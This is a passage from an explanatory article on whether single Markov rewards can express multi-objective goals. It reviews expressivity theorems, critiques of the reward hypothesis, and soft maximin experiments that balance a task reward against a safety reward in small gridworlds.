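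Later formal work mostly concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. Suppose an agent has two actions and must choose a different one in each of two states, but either action can go with either state. A reward that makes both assignments optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so it also allows the agent to choose the same action in both states, which breaks the requirement. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists.

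The grid example depends on the choice of state. If the state included the previous move, a penalty for turning would express the task perfectly.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that, with several goals, if a Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as a rule based on the goals' average returns, then a weighted sum of the goals' rewards gives that ranking too. So, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on the lowest of those average returns, a strict priority among the goals, or a limit on one goal.

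A reward can make the balanced policy optimal without ranking all policies correctly. For example, it can give 0 for that policy's actions and −1 for any other action. But the designer must already know the policy to write this reward, and it barely distinguishes better imperfect policies from worse ones. Since training rarely finds the optimum, the paper argues that a reward should get the whole ranking right. For the coin toss, no reward can meet even the weaker standard of making only the preferred policy optimal, because whenever a mixture is optimal, so are the policies it mixes.

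According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth about delay and discounting. One of the classical axioms implies that a random mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The minimum of the average outcome violates this, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 0, but a coin toss between them averages (5, 5) and scores 5. The average of each episode's minimum is an expected utility, so it satisfies all four classical axioms, and the fifth is the only one it can violate.

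*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a total that equals, say, the logarithm of another reward's total on every trajectory. The reward from *AETDICE* can do this if the state includes the running total. These results largely settle the claim about risk made by Silver and colleagues, which holds if the designer may extend the state but fails if the state is fixed.

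### What an agent can learn from one reward

None of these theorems establishes whether an agent will learn well. Abel and colleagues explicitly exclude learning from their analysis, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* notes that much of the historical appeal of Markov rewards is computational, because they fit existing planning and learning algorithms.

The central claim of Silver and colleagues, however, is about what agents learn to do. In their example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, understand tides and persuade people to help. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, including knowledge and imitation. Their main objection about learning is that an agent that receives only the total reward can't prepare for a change in its goals, while one that also receives its components can learn about goals it doesn't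 yet pursue. The experiments with successor features support this objection.

Their argument from biology is weaker. They note that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry, and conclude that no fixed exchange rate connects its drives. But a reward can depend on hunger and still be a single number, as the homeostatic rewards were. They also concede that evolution, which has one objective, produced animals with many, and that an artificial agent might likewise develop its own internal rewards, but they think it more practical to build these in.

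They also argue that pursuing one reward without limit is dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Separate objectives would make trade-offs easier to inspect and correct, but they wouldn't necessarily make an agent safe, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach offers no guarantee for a superhuman system.

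### Soft maximin for a task and a safety goal

In 2021, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested non-linear utilities on agents with one reward for a task and another for avoiding damage. Their most successful function transforms each goal's Q-value x and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

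Each extra unit of gain adds less to the score than the one before, while the penalty for each extra unit of loss rises rapidly. The balanced policy, (4, 4), scores 3.22 and each extreme scores 2.40, so this agent would choose the balanced policy. Unlike with the soft minimum above, improving an objective never lowers the score.

The tests used four small grids. In two, the agent carries bottles and sometimes drops one, which either breaks or can be picked up again. In another, it has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. In the last, it can take six moves through doors it leaves open, eight if it closes them, or ten by a longer route. The researchers compared the soft function with a thresholded method, which first secures a minimum level of safety and then pursues the task. They also multiplied each reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. The table gives average scores during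 training, with the soft function first and the thresholded method second.

| Environment | Original rewards | Task reward × 100 | Safety reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 5.38 / 2.04 | −4.33 / −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 27.11 / 27.41 | 16.39 / 17.02 |
| Box | 11.06 / 10.91 | 10.86 / 9.90 | 2.97 / 10.67 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.98 / 2.06 |

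The soft function had a clear lead only with the breakable bottles, where it also caused less damage in eight of the nine settings. With unbreakable bottles, it caused more damage than the thresholded method at every scale. After 5,000 episodes, all the methods performed about equally well, so they differed in how many mistakes the agents made while learning.

A larger task reward did the function little harm, because the logarithm flattens gains, but a larger safety reward badly hurt its performance in three of the four grids. The exponential magnifies losses so steeply that a loss of 3 on one goal outweighs a gain of more than 100 million on the other. The designers intended inputs between about −3 and 3, but some penalties in these tasks were as large as 50. A designer who uses a non-linear utility therefore still has to choose the scale of each reward carefully.

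The score in the table is a weighted sum, in which a unit of safety counts 10 to 50 times as much as a unit of the task. The experiment therefore measured how fast agents learned to score well under fixed weights, and didn't test a preference that weights can't express. It also had no agent that maximised a weighted sum, so it can't show that the non-linearity was necessary. In a later journal version, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas added a foraging task with a new resource that never ran out. Agents using their function collected more of the new resource and very slightly less of the old one, and responded more to rewards, than agents using an earlier non-linear method.

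Strict versions of the minimum also often give inaction the best score when there are many goals, because almost any action slightly harms at least one of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help whenever the non-linear rule rules out an action that a weighted sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains.
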